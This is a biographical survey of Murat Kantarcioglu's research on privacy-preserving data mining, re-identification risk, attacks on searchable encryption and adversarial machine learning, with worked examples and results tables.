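# Murat Kantarcioglu: career and research in data security, privacy and adversarial machine learning

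## Education and doctoral research at Purdue, 2000–2005

Murat Kantarcioglu is a computer scientist who studies data security, privacy and how machine learning behaves under attack. He is a professor at Virginia Tech and previously worked at the University of Texas at Dallas for nearly two decades. He began his research as a doctoral student at Purdue University in Indiana, where he studied how organisations can find patterns in their combined records when they cannot show those records to one another.

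### Degrees, internships and the CERIAS award

Kantarcioglu graduated from Middle East Technical University in Ankara in 2000 with a degree in computer engineering and a minor in finance, according to Virginia Tech's profile *Murat Kantarcioglu*. He then moved to Purdue, where he was a teaching assistant for a year and a research assistant from 2001 to 2005. He earned a master's degree in computer science there in 2002 and both a graduate certificate in applied statistics and a doctorate in 2005.

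His adviser was Chris Clifton, a database researcher. The two later also worked together on classifiers that face adversaries. Clifton came to Purdue in fall 2001 from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, according to Purdue University's *Christopher W. Clifton*. Jaideep Vaidya, a fellow student, worked with Clifton on closely related problems.

Kantarcioglu interned at NEC's research laboratories under Wen-Syan Li in the summers of 2002 and 2003, and at IBM's Almaden laboratory under Rakesh Agrawal in the summer of 2004, according to the University of Texas at Dallas profile *Murat Kantarcioglu*. With Ramakrishnan Srikant, Agrawal had published a standard algorithm for mining association rules in 1994 and, in 2000, one of the two papers that started research on privacy-preserving data mining.

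In March 2005 Kantarcioglu received the Diamond Award of CERIAS, Purdue's centre for information security. His Dallas profile calls it an award for outstanding academic achievement. According to Purdue University's *Ashish Kundu Receives CERIAS Diamond Award* (2011), it goes to the student who has made the most impressive transformation, from "coal" to "diamond".

### Why data mining was controversial in 2003

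Data mining is the automated search for patterns in large collections of data. In 2003 many Americans knew the phrase from Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to detect terrorists by analysing personal records on a vast scale. On 16 January Senator Russ Feingold and three fellow Democrats introduced the Data-Mining Moratorium Act. The bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2003), would have stopped data mining at the Department of Defense, and similar programmes at the Department of Homeland Security, until Congress passed a law authorising it. It exempted searches of public information and searches based on suspicion of a particular person. Feingold pointed to credit agencies that mix up John R. Smith with John D. Smith, and argued that such errors could ensnare many innocent people.

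The American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Tax Reform both backed the bill, according to Route Fifty's *Senators seek to quash HSD data mining* (2003). A week after Feingold's speech, the Senate unanimously agreed to add a moratorium on the Pentagon programme to a spending bill, according to McCullagh's *Senate limits Pentagon 'data-mining'*.

Computer scientists were divided. Barbara Simons and Purdue's Eugene Spafford, writing for USACM (2003), the public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, doubted that anyone could keep such databases secure. They added that a system that screens a whole population labels many law-abiding people as suspects even if its false positive rate is tiny. In July the association's data mining group answered with an open letter, *"Data Mining" Is NOT Against Civil Liberties* (announced in Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2003). Agrawal was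 among those who signed it.

Kantarcioglu took a position between the two. In his thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Data Mining and Processing on Horizontally Partitioned Data* (2005), he wrote that the moratorium bill rested on a fear of government searches for information about individuals, which is not what researchers mean by data mining. But he thought part of the worry was sound. Mining usually begins by gathering data into one warehouse, and data of little sensitivity can become highly sensitive when combined with other data. In 2005, for example, intruders stole at least 263,000 transaction records that CardSystems, a credit card payment processor, had kept for research. Clifton, Jiang and colleagues (2007), in *Is Privacy Still an Issue for Data Mining?*, observed that without data mining the company would have had no reason to keep the records, "and thus nothing to steal".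 Kantarcioglu proposed leaving the data where it was and mining it there.

### Association rules and divided data

He and Clifton first worked on association rules, which are statements of the form "records that contain A and B usually also contain C". A rule's support is the share of all records that contain A, B and C together. Its confidence is the share of the records with A and B that also contain C. A data miner sets a minimum for each and looks for every rule that meets both. Most of the work is in finding the frequent itemsets, the combinations of items whose support reaches the minimum.

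The data in their problem is horizontally partitioned: several organisations, or sites, hold the same kinds of fields about different people, as credit card companies do with their separate customers. (When a university and a hospital hold different facts about the same students, the data is vertically partitioned and needs other methods.)

Such sites can easily find rules across their combined data without exchanging individual records. Any itemset that is frequent in the combined data must be frequent at one site at least, so each site can name its own frequent itemsets, all sites can report their counts for each one named, and anyone can add up the counts. But every site then sees every other site's statistics. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Mining of Association Rules on Horizontally Partitioned Data* (Kantarcioglu and Clifton, 2004) gives the example of insurers pooling patient data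 for a public health agency. One insurer's records might show a high rate of complications after some procedure. The insurer would like to know if the others see the same thing, but if they do not, it has good reason to keep its own figure private.

Secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography, lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The classic case is Andrew Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer and learn nothing else about each other's wealth. Yao showed that any function with a reasonably small circuit can be computed this way. His general construction was far too slow for data mining, so the research problem was to find a method fast enough for this one task.

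Agrawal and Srikant had proposed a rival approach in 2000 that adds random noise to the data before mining. This hides values even from the miner but gives approximate results, and Kantarcioglu and Clifton wanted exact ones. They presented a first version of their protocol at a workshop in Madison, Wisconsin, in June 2002, and the journal version followed in September 2004.

### Pooling the candidates

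The protocol handles single items first, then pairs, then larger itemsets. In each round, the sites start by compiling a shared list of candidates (every itemset that is frequent at one or more sites) without revealing which site contributed which itemset.

For this they use commutative encryption, in which several parties can encrypt a message in turn and get the same result in any order. In the Pohlig–Hellman scheme, which the paper uses as its example, all sites share a large prime number p and each has a secret exponent e. To encrypt a message M, a site computes M^e and keeps the remainder after division by p. If p is 23, the message is 5, and two sites have exponents 3 and 7, encrypting first with 3 gives 10, and encrypting that with 7 gives 14. In the opposite order, the first step gives 17 and the second again gives 14. Two sites that nominate the same itemset therefore end up with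 the same fully encrypted number, and different itemsets never produce the same one.

The steps are these:

1. Each site encrypts its own frequent itemsets and adds encrypted fakes, so that the length of its list gives nothing away.
2. The lists travel around a ring, and every site adds its own layer of encryption to every list.
3. One site collects the lists of the odd-numbered sites and another those of the even-numbered sites. They strike out duplicates and merge the two collections. The odd–even split keeps a site from recognising its own itemsets in their fully encrypted form.
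4. The merged list goes around the ring again while each site removes its layer. The last site discards the fakes and sends everyone the plain list of candidates.

In the raw scheme, if one message is the square of another, the same relation holds between their encrypted forms, and an observer can spot it. Kantarcioglu and Clifton therefore had the originating site hash each itemset before encrypting it, a remedy they took from earlier work by Bernardo Huberman and colleagues.

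### Testing each candidate

The sites must now find out which candidates are frequent overall, and they must do it without disclosing their counts. A little algebra helps. An itemset reaches the threshold s in the combined data exactly when

Σ (matches at site i − s × records at site i) ≥ 0.

Each term is the site's excess, meaning how many more or fewer matches it has than the threshold requires of that site alone. Each site can compute its excess privately, and only the sign of the sum matters.

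Suppose the threshold is 5% and three sites hold 100, 200 and 300 records. The first site picks a random mask, here 17, adds its excess and passes the total to the second. The second site, and then the third, adds its own excess and passes on the new total.

| Site | Records | Needed at 5% | Matches | Excess | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 9 | +4 | 17 + 4 = 21 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 21 − 2 = 19 |
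| 3 | 300 | 15 | 14 | −1 | 19 − 1 = 18 |

Site 3 now holds 18, and site 1 knows the mask, 17. The two sites run a secure comparison, which is Yao's millionaires' problem again, and learn only that the total is not below the mask, so the itemset passes. It actually has 31 matches in 600 records, just over the 30 required. Only site 1 would have nominated it, since its support is below 5% at each of the other two sites.

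The mask hides the numbers because the sites do their arithmetic on a circle, like hours on a clock, with at least twice as many positions as there are records, or at least 1,200 in this example. The mask is equally likely to land anywhere on the circle, so the 21 that site 2 receives could have come from any excess. Negative sums wrap around to the upper half of the circle, which the comparison treats as a failure. The same procedure tests a rule's confidence, with each site subtracting the required share of its records containing A and B from the number that also contain C.

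### Leaks, assumptions and cost

The protocol leaks some information, and Kantarcioglu and Clifton proved a limit on what it can reveal. Every site sees all the candidate itemsets, including those later rejected, and so learns that each is frequent at one or more sites. The sites that merge the encrypted lists can also learn how many itemsets various groups of sites have in common, though not which ones. Kantarcioglu and Clifton accepted these leaks in exchange for speed and considered them harmless in most uses.

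In his thesis, Kantarcioglu imagined a case in which he judged the leak unacceptable. Small steel mills pool data on defects, and one mill has secretly found a way to make high-grade steel from scrap. He suggested that mills could nominate itemsets they do not support. These fake itemsets would fail the later test anyway, and the leaked count would become only an upper limit.

The proof also assumes that the sites are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but may study everything they see. Kantarcioglu and Clifton thought this fairly realistic, since parties who mine data for mutual benefit want a correct answer. But in 2007, Clifton and his colleagues wrote that the assumption was not good enough for many practical applications, and that methods able to withstand cheating were still too slow.

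The sites must also not collude. In the example above, site 1 sent 21 and site 3 received 19, so together they can work out that site 2's excess is −2. A known remedy is for each site to split its number into random pieces and distribute them among the others, so that nearly all the sites would have to collude to expose one. No remedy exists with only two sites, because if a rule holds overall but not in one site's data, that site can infer that it holds in the other's, however good the cryptography.

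Encrypting one itemset took 0.00428 seconds on a 700 MHz Pentium 3. Kantarcioglu and Clifton combined that timing with another group's published experiment on three sites and 500,000 records, which had taken about 800 seconds without any protection. They estimated that encryption would add some 430 seconds at each site and the comparisons another 170, an increase of roughly 75 percent at worst. These were projections, not timings of a complete run, but by these estimates the added time was practical for 2004. Computing time does not seem to have held the technology back. In 2007 Clifton and colleagues described the commercial impact of the whole field as "little or none" and urged researchers to look for uses that made business sense.

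### When results themselves violate privacy

The methods described so far protect the computation, but participants still receive its output, which early work in the field tended to assume was safe. In a tutorial that Kantarcioglu helped to prepare, Clifton (2002) said that results "need not violate privacy", because rules and classifiers contain no individually identifiable values. In *Defining Privacy for Data Mining*, from the same year, Clifton, Kantarcioglu and Vaidya conceded that it was unclear what "privacy preserving" meant.

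Kantarcioglu, the statistician Jiashun Jin and Clifton took up the problem in a 2004 paper, "When do data mining results violate privacy?" Suppose several hospitals jointly train a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories, to predict a disease from age, address and occupation. Flawless cryptography prevents each hospital from seeing the others' records. Anyone who obtains the classifier can still enter public facts about a neighbour and get a prediction of the neighbour's health. If the prediction is good, the neighbour loses some privacy, even without ever having been a patient at any of the hospitals.

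A model can also do harm indirectly, by predicting something innocuous that an attacker did not know and can use to guess something sensitive. In the thesis version of the work, Kantarcioglu analyses this case mathematically and tests it on standard public data sets, including two on credit, by varying how well the attacker can estimate one attribute and measuring the effect on classification. He also gives ways to compute a lower bound on the privacy loss from releasing a model.

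Researchers had not settled how to measure such a loss. Clifton and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a model's low average accuracy does not protect the person whose secret it infers correctly. Findings about large groups can also expose individuals. For example, a finding that 99.9% of a hospital's patients are diabetic exposes nearly all of them. *Providing k-Anonymity in Data Mining*, by Friedman, Wolff and Schuster, later offered one formal test for proving that a given model does not single out anyone from a group of at least k people.

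The last technical chapter of the thesis covers how to apply a model once it has been built. The US government was then planning to rate every airline passenger green, yellow or red, and critics feared both discriminatory rules and the exposure of personal data. Kantarcioglu described a scheme in which one party holds the passenger data, another holds the secret rules, and a third matches the two in encrypted form. A separate check can show whether the rule that decided a case is on a forbidden list, without revealing the rule. In his tests, rating a passenger with 25 attributes against 500 rules took 275 milliseconds on average, excluding network time. The scheme depends on the three parties not colluding, but Kantarcioglu saw a benefit in this weakness because, under a court order, any two of them could expose what the third was hiding.

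## UT Dallas: the Data Security and Privacy Lab and research on private data, 2005–2024

Kantarcioglu joined the University of Texas at Dallas as an assistant professor in 2005, the year he finished his thesis. At Purdue he had mostly studied how organisations that follow the rules can compute a result together. In Dallas he often measured how much an outside attacker could infer from data that looked safe to publish or store.

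### Posts, funding and collaborators

He became a tenured associate professor in 2011, a full professor in 2015 and Ashbel Smith Professor, a named professorship, in 2021. He directed the university's Data Security and Privacy Lab. His funders included the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Murat Kantarcioglu, PhD*.

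In 2009 the National Science Foundation gave Kantarcioglu a CAREER award, a competitive grant for junior faculty. According to the University of Texas at Dallas, it provided $400,000 over five years for work on privacy technology for online health and government services. While still an assistant professor, he was also co-investigator on a $1 million genomics privacy project at Vanderbilt University. Existing ways of protecting medical records did not suit databanks that combine records from many institutions.

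Bradley Malin, a biomedical informatics specialist at Vanderbilt, became Kantarcioglu's main partner in research on health data. At Dallas, Kantarcioglu worked with Bhavani Thuraisingham on social networks. The two also wrote a 2014 book, with Tyrone Cadenhead and Vaibhav Khadilkar, on tracking where data comes from and limiting what readers can infer from it. With Latifur Khan, Fahad Shaon and Zhiqiang Lin, he built SGX-BigMatrix (2017), a system that analyses encrypted data inside a protected area of an Intel processor. He worked with Elisa Bertino of Purdue on matching records privately.

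Kantarcioglu was visiting faculty at the Air Force Research Lab in the summers of 2011 and 2012. In 2013 he became a visiting scholar at Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, and he later published with its founder, Latanya Sweeney, on data about people's movements and on artificial data that can stand in for real records. From 2020 he was also a visiting scholar at the RISE Lab of the University of California, Berkeley. His Purdue protocols had assumed that parties computing together on private data would not cheat. At Berkeley he worked with Raluca Ada Popa and others on HOLMES, a system that checks for malicious inputs in such computations.

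In 2017 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, gave him its Technical Achievement Award in Intelligence and Security Informatics for his overall research on data security and privacy. In 2019 he received the Test of Time Award from SACMAT, an access control conference run by the Association for Computing Machinery. His UT Dallas profile does not name the winning paper.

### Predicting politics from Facebook profiles

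In the late 2000s Facebook grouped many of its users into regional networks and, by default, showed a user's whole profile to everyone in the same network. Kantarcioglu, Thuraisingham, Jack Lindamood and Raymond Heatherly used this to test how well a stranger could predict something a user had chosen not to reveal. *Inferring Private Information Using Social Network Data* (Lindamood, Heatherly et al., 2009) described a program that collected every profile it could see in the Dallas/Fort Worth network. It gathered more than 167,000 profiles, which held nearly 4.5 million separate details, and more than 3 million links between friends. The test group was the about 35,000 users who had described themselves as liberal or conservative.

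The prediction method was a modified form of naive Bayes, which treats each detail in a profile as a separate piece of evidence. As an invented example, suppose there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, that 6% of liberals and 2% of conservatives belong to a certain group, and that 4% of liberals and 2% of conservatives list a certain film. A group member is then three times as likely to be liberal as conservative, and a user who lists the film is twice as likely. For a user who does both, the method multiplies these ratios to get odds of six to one of being liberal, or a probability of about 86%. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, among liberals and among conservatives, listing the film is unrelated to joining the group.

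A second classifier relied only on the user's friends, giving more weight to friends who resembled the user. A third averaged the first two. In each of five runs, the researchers trained the classifiers on a random half of the users and tested them on the other half. They then repeated the test after deleting the ten most revealing traits from all profiles, the ten most revealing links from each user, or both.

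| Classifier | Nothing deleted | 10 links deleted | 10 traits deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 75.3% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 67.9% |
| Profile details only | 79.4% | 79.4% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Friendship links only | 71.6% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| Average of details and links | 79.7% | 78.0% | 71.8% | 70.7% |

The combined classifier was right about 80% of the time, but information about friends added almost nothing to its accuracy beyond what the profile provided, so deleting links alone was a weak defence. Lindamood and colleagues concluded that deleting both traits and links worked best, though they doubted that a social network would remain usable afterwards. In their results, deleting both lowered the combined classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point more than deleting traits alone.

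Deleting the most revealing trait, which pointed to liberals, reduced the profile classifier's accuracy to about that of always guessing the larger political group. Also deleting the second most revealing trait, which pointed to conservatives, brought the accuracy back up. A user who removes one telling detail therefore cannot count on lasting protection, because the effect depends on what everyone else has removed.

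The researchers did not say what share of the test group belonged to the larger camp, so it is hard to say how far 80% improves on guessing. They also tested the method on people who had stated their politics publicly, and those who keep quiet may be harder to classify. The University of Texas at Dallas reported that Kantarcioglu was also asking whether an employer could use such data to predict who would make a good employee, and that he saw benign uses, such as helping city planners decide where to put health clinics. Heatherly, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham published a fuller study of defences in 2013.

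### Guessing the words behind encrypted searches

A company that stores its email on someone else's server can encrypt the email first, but then the server cannot search it. Searchable encryption solves this with an encrypted index. To look for a word, the company sends a scrambled version of it, called a trapdoor, and the server returns the matching emails without learning the word or reading the emails.

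The server still sees which documents it returns for each trapdoor, a record known as the access pattern. Designers of these schemes knew about this leak and mostly accepted it, because hiding it was slow. In *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption* (2012), Mohammad Saiful Islam, Mehmet Kuzu and Kantarcioglu set out to measure what an eavesdropper could do with it. The three worked together in Dallas, and the CAREER award partly funded the research.

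Their attacker observes the searches and the matching documents, and has a table of how often any two words occur together in documents of this kind. The attacker might build this table from public documents or from a leaked part of the collection. The attacker may also know the words behind a few of the searches, but the attack does not require this.

The authors illustrate the idea with a collection of documents about baseball in which "New", "York" and "Yankees" often appear together. Suppose that the attacker's table puts "New" and "York" together in 30% of documents, and each of them with "Yankees" in 20%. The attacker sees three trapdoors and compares two guesses. (The percentages are invented.)

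| Pair of trapdoors | Documents matching both | Forecast if 3 is "Yankees" | Forecast if 1 is "Yankees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 and 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 and 3 | 20% | 20% | 30% |

For each guess, the attacker adds up the squared differences between the observed and forecast shares. The first guess scores 0 and the second scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so trapdoor 3 is "Yankees". The attacker cannot tell from these pairs which of the other two is "New", but may be able to after further searches.

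The full attack looks for the assignment of words to trapdoors that minimizes this sum across all pairs. Islam and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They instead used simulated annealing, which starts from a rough assignment and changes it a little at a time, keeping improvements and occasionally accepting a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

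They tested the attack on 30,109 sent emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. A federal regulator had made the emails public. Dropping the 200 most common words and reducing the rest to their roots left about 77,000 words, and the simulated client searched only for the most frequent ones. With 1,500 possible words and 150 searches, the attack identified nearly 80% of the searches even when the attacker knew none of them in advance. It identified almost all of them with 500 possible words and most of them with 2,500. No run took more than 14 hours on a desktop computer.

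The proposed defence adds false matches to the index until every word has the same list of documents as several others. If "merger" appears in documents 1, 2 and 5 and "lawsuit" in 2 and 3, the index lists both under 1, 2, 3 and 5. The client discards the false matches after decrypting them. If each group has at least α words, even an attacker who has the whole index can identify the right word with probability at most 1/α.

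In the tests with groups of two to five words, an attacker who already knew 15% of the searches learned practically none of the others. Islam and colleagues reported an overhead of three to five document retrievals per request. They estimated that one of the most efficient versions of oblivious RAM, a technique that hides the access pattern completely, would need over 1,000 retrievals for a collection of 1,024 items. They warned that their padding stops only this attack, and that someone who also counts how often each search recurs might still learn something.

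### How much the attacker must already know

The 80% result depends heavily on the attacker's table of word pairs. In most of the 2012 experiments, the table was perfect because it came from the same emails the client was searching. When the researchers added random noise to the table, the attack still identified a reasonable number of searches. But a table built from different documents may contain errors that random noise does not imitate.

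In 2015 David Cash, Paul Grubbs, Jason Perry and Thomas Ristenpart repeated the attack with separate documents for the attacker and the client. According to *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020), it recovered no searches. Cash and his colleagues then gave the attacker part of the client's actual collection. The attack worked reasonably well only when the attacker had at least 95% of the documents, and with 70% it recovered 5% of the searches. They developed a stronger attack that also counts how many documents each search returns, but it still needed 80% of the documents to recover 40% of the searches.

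Blackstone and colleagues doubted that an attacker would often have so much of the collection. A client that stores documents remotely normally deletes its own copies, and one that kept three quarters of them could simply search those copies locally. They also criticised the choice of search words, which covered only 2,500 of 77,000. When they tried words that matched fewer than 20 emails, the 2012 attack found nothing, even when the attacker had the entire collection. They considered the attack mainly of theoretical interest.

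The leak itself turned out to be more dangerous than this suggests. One of the new attacks by Blackstone and colleagues uses the full access pattern and achieved high recovery rates when the attacker knew as little as 5% of the documents, provided that the client searched for fairly common words. They credited Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu with starting this line of research. The 2012 paper was right that access patterns deserved attention, but its headline figure greatly overstated what its attack could do to a client whose documents were still secret.

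### Matching patients without sharing names

Much of Kantarcioglu's work with Malin concerned the more practical problem of how researchers who combine records from several hospitals can tell which ones belong to the same patient. Names and birth dates would be enough to match most records, but hospitals cannot freely exchange them.

Secure multiparty computation can compare the records in secret, but comparing every record at one hospital with every record at another takes a very long time. Kantarcioglu, Ali Inan, Gabriel Ghinita and Bertino developed a hybrid method in which the hospitals first exchange less precise versions of their records, for example with an age range instead of an exact age. Two records whose ranges do not overlap cannot describe the same person, so the hospitals can rule out that pair and use cryptography only for the remaining pairs. This could cut the running time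 to about 1% of what a purely cryptographic method takes.

Csaba Tóth, Elizabeth Durham, Kantarcioglu, Yuan Xue and Malin later produced SOEMPI, a software toolkit for private record linkage. Their paper on it won the Homer R. Warner Award at the American Medical Informatics Association's 2014 symposium, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Bradley Malin and Colleagues Receive Homer Warner Award at AMIA Conference*. The award includes a cash prize and goes to the symposium paper that best describes ways of improving how computers acquire and manage information, according to AMIA's *Homer R. Warner Award*.

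### Re-identification as a game

Once researchers have combined such records, they often want to share them. The American health privacy rules, HIPAA, let them do so freely after de-identification. The usual route, Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of information to remove or blur. For instance, researchers must cut ZIP codes to their first three digits and put everyone aged 90 or over in one group. A second route allows a release if an expert finds the risk of re-identification "very small", given who is likely to receive the data.

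Researchers had repeatedly shown that someone could identify the people in such records, for example by linking the records to voter lists. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2015) argued that these demonstrations showed re-identification was possible, but not how likely it was. The team, which included Malin, Kantarcioglu, Weiyi Xia, Ellen Wright Clayton, Ranjit Ganta and Heatherly, modelled the release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The publisher decides how much detail to release about each person, and the recipient then decides whether trying to identify that person is worth the money.

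If n people in the population match the released details, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/n. A successful attempt costs the publisher L and, for simplicity, is assumed to earn the attacker the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker c. The attacker therefore expects to make L/n − c, and acts only if this is above zero.

The researchers set L at $300, close to the average fine per record in eight recent data breaches, and c at $4, roughly the price of a basic report from an online data broker. With these values, an attack is profitable only when fewer than 75 people match. They divided a genetics project's $22.3 million grant by its 18,663 records to value a fully detailed record at $1,200 to the publisher, and they assigned less value to blurred records.

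One of their examples is a 48-year-old Asian woman in ZIP code 38363, in Tennessee.

| | Safe Harbor | Publisher's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 48 | 48 |
| Race and sex | Asian, female | Hidden |
| ZIP code | First three digits | All five digits |
| People who match | 7 | About 96 |
| Attacker's expected winnings | $42.86 | $3.12 |
| After the $4 cost | $38.86 | −$0.88 |
| Attacker's decision | Attack | Leave alone |
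| Publisher's expected payoff | $776.30 | $1,049.70 |

Safe Harbor makes the ZIP code less precise but leaves her race and sex, which single her out in a place where few residents are Asian. The alternative hides her race and sex but keeps the full ZIP code. The ZIP code is worth more to the publisher because, in the model, a detail's value depends on how many possibilities it rules out.

Wan and colleagues then applied the model to 32,561 records from the 1994 census, to which they had added Tennessee ZIP codes. They tested Safe Harbor, the publisher's most profitable policy, a policy under which an attack is never worthwhile, and one that blurs the data at least as much as Safe Harbor does.

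| Policy | Publisher's average payoff per record | Records worth attacking | Expected re-identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | $852.06 | 873 | 58 |
| Most profitable | $1,195.50 | 7,122 | 359 |
| No attack worthwhile | $1,169.80 | 0 | 0 |
| At least as strict as Safe Harbor | $852.51 | 295 | 9 |

The no-attack policy gives the publisher about 98% of the highest possible payoff and releases nearly 63% of the records without blurring. It offers more value and less risk than Safe Harbor. The most profitable policy is harder to defend because it would expose about six times as many people as Safe Harbor. Harm to the people in the records, who are not players in the game, counts only as a fine that the publisher might pay.

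The dollar figures are rough proxies. To the researchers' knowledge, no regulator had fined anyone for re-identification, so they used fines for data breaches, which ranged from $1.80 to $1,689.20 per record. These fines also go to the government, not to the attacker. The main comparisons held when the team varied the amounts widely. But varying the amounts does not account for an attacker who targets a particular person for reasons other than money, such as a jealous former spouse, and the "zero risk" of the no-attack policy does not cover that case.

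The 2015 model is also limited to attackers with only one outside source of data. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* (2021) extended the game to attackers who combine several sources in stages, and found that publishers could still share most of the data in large genomic collections at low risk. Malin, Kantarcioglu and others had released an open-source tool for game-theoretic de-identification in 2017. In 2023, many of the same researchers published a paper on managing re-identification risk in All of Us, a National Institutes of Health research programme that collects health data from volunteers across the United States.

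## Research on machine learning under attack, 2006–2024

Spam filters, fraud detectors and virus scanners learn from past examples, so the people they target can study these systems and change their own behaviour in response. Alongside his privacy research at Dallas, Kantarcioglu worked on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. His main collaborators on this work were Bowei Xi, a statistician at Purdue, and Yan Zhou, a computer scientist at Dallas.

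### Detectors and people who adapt

A trained detector is reliable only if the data it later classifies resembles its training data. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Zhou illustrated this in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) with PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDF files. It was trained on 5,000 malicious and more than 100,000 harmless documents, and its reported accuracy was above 99%. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov then inserted dummy content into malicious files, and PDFrate's suspicion score for them fell from nearly 100% to about 33%. The files remained harmful because PDF readers skip the inserted content, as Kantarcioglu and Xi explained in their 2016 tutorial, *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*.

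Defenders can retrain the detector, but the attackers then adapt again. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) asked whether this cycle eventually stabilizes and how well the detector performs when it does.

They imagined malware that sends spam from hijacked computers, and a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a set number of emails a day. The attacker sends fewer emails to stay below the limit, and the defender lowers the limit in response. But the attacker earns little from sending very few emails, and a limit that is too low flags ordinary users. At some point, which game theorists call an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing anything. If the detector still misses too much spam at that point, the defender needs to measure something else.

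### An attacker who moves first

Kantarcioglu and colleagues modelled the contest between attacker and defender as a Stackelberg game. The attacker moves first by altering the bad items, and the defender then retrains the classifier on the altered data. The attacker anticipates the retraining and picks the alteration that will earn the most after it. Kantarcioglu and others later modelled re-identification as a Stackelberg game too, but with the publisher of the data moving first.

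In the simplest version, a bad item that gets through earns

profit = max(k − a × size of the change, 0),

where k is what an unaltered item would earn and a is the penalty for each unit of change. An advertisement disguised as a call for academic papers may pass the filter, for instance, but it sells nothing. The attacker's total gain depends on both the profit per item and the share of items that pass. With one feature, a computer can simply try every alteration on a fine grid. With several, the researchers used simulated annealing, the search method that Kantarcioglu later used against encrypted searches, or a faster approximation that treats each feature separately.

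The model can help a defender decide what to measure. In one example, half of all items are bad, an unaltered bad item earns 1, and the defender can use only one of three features. Each feature averages 1 among good items and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. (The initial error rates below follow from the overlap of the curves.)

| Feature | Average among bad items | Profit lost per unit of change | Error rate at first | Error rate at equilibrium |
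|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| B | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

In their tutorial, Kantarcioglu and Xi used an example comparing features A, B and C to warn against simply choosing the most predictive feature or the one that is hardest to change. Feature C separates the groups best at first, but attackers can fake it with no effort, so it ends up performing worst. Feature A is so hard to fake that attackers rarely try, but it was never very accurate. Feature B is the best choice in the long run.

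In a simulation with five features, one pair of features misclassified 2.3% of items at first and 29.7% after the attacker adapted. Since 30% of the items were bad, a filter that let everything through would have done about as well. The error rate of the pair that held up best rose from 7.7% to 12.5%.

### Lying on loan applications

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also tried the model on 5,850 applications to Lending Club, an online lender, which they downloaded in February 2010. The lender reliably checked credit reports, asked only some applicants for proof of employment, and never verified home ownership. A classifier using 15 features, such as income, debts and credit score, separated good from bad applications with 89.95% accuracy.

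The researchers then calculated how applicants who were bad credit risks would alter their answers. If lying cost nothing, accuracy fell to about 61%. If it cost $500 to improve any of five credit-related features by one level, accuracy fell only to 72.28%, and penalties between $300 and $600 gave similar results. They concluded that the lender did not need to plan for the worst case, since doing so might mean charging honest borrowers more. Lenders can also use the model to estimate how much a new check would help, because verifying an answer makes it more expensive to fake.

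The researchers simulated the lies behind these figures. They also created many of the "bad" applications by taking ones that the lender had removed for various reasons, cutting the stated income to a third, tripling the debt ratio and lowering the credit score. This probably made the bad group easier to recognise at the start.

Kantarcioglu's model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain and that the defender sees the altered data before responding. It suits a defender who can retrain quickly and wants to know whether retraining will be enough. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), Brückner and Scheffer had the defender move first, as when an email provider installs a filter and spammers then write their messages with that filter in mind. Their version suits a defender who cannot retrain quickly.

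### A classifier that expects altered data

A defender can also prepare for alterations before they happen. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu, Thuraisingham and Xi (2012) adapted the support vector machine, a standard method that separates two groups of examples with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them. They designed two versions, both of which assume that attackers can alter malicious examples but not innocent ones.

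The "free-range" version allows an attacker to move any feature some fraction of the way towards its highest or lowest possible value. The "restrained" version assumes that attackers imitate innocent examples but lose something by changing too much. If a feature has the value x and the attacker is aiming for t, the attacker may cover at most this share of the distance:

1 − C × |t − x| / (|x| + |t|).

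C runs from 0 to 1, and lower values allow for more aggressive attacks. With C at 0.5, an attacker trying to lower a feature from 6 to 2 can move it 75% of the way, to 3. If the feature starts at 18, the attacker can move it only 60% of the way to 2. For data in which the two groups lie close together, Zhou and colleagues used a simpler constant that scales the whole allowed change.

The training procedure finds the most damaging permitted change to each malicious example, then places the boundary to minimize the total loss in this worst case. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

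Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails and 350,000 web pages. They moved each spam example in the test data partway towards a randomly chosen innocent one. They deliberately chose an attack that did not match either version's assumptions. The table compares an ordinary support vector machine with the restrained version at a mid-range setting.

| Distance moved | Email: ordinary | Email: restrained | Web pages: ordinary | Web pages: restrained |
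|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 76.9% | 83.3% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 77.2% |
| 70% | 68.6% | 80.4% | 51.2% | 64.1% |
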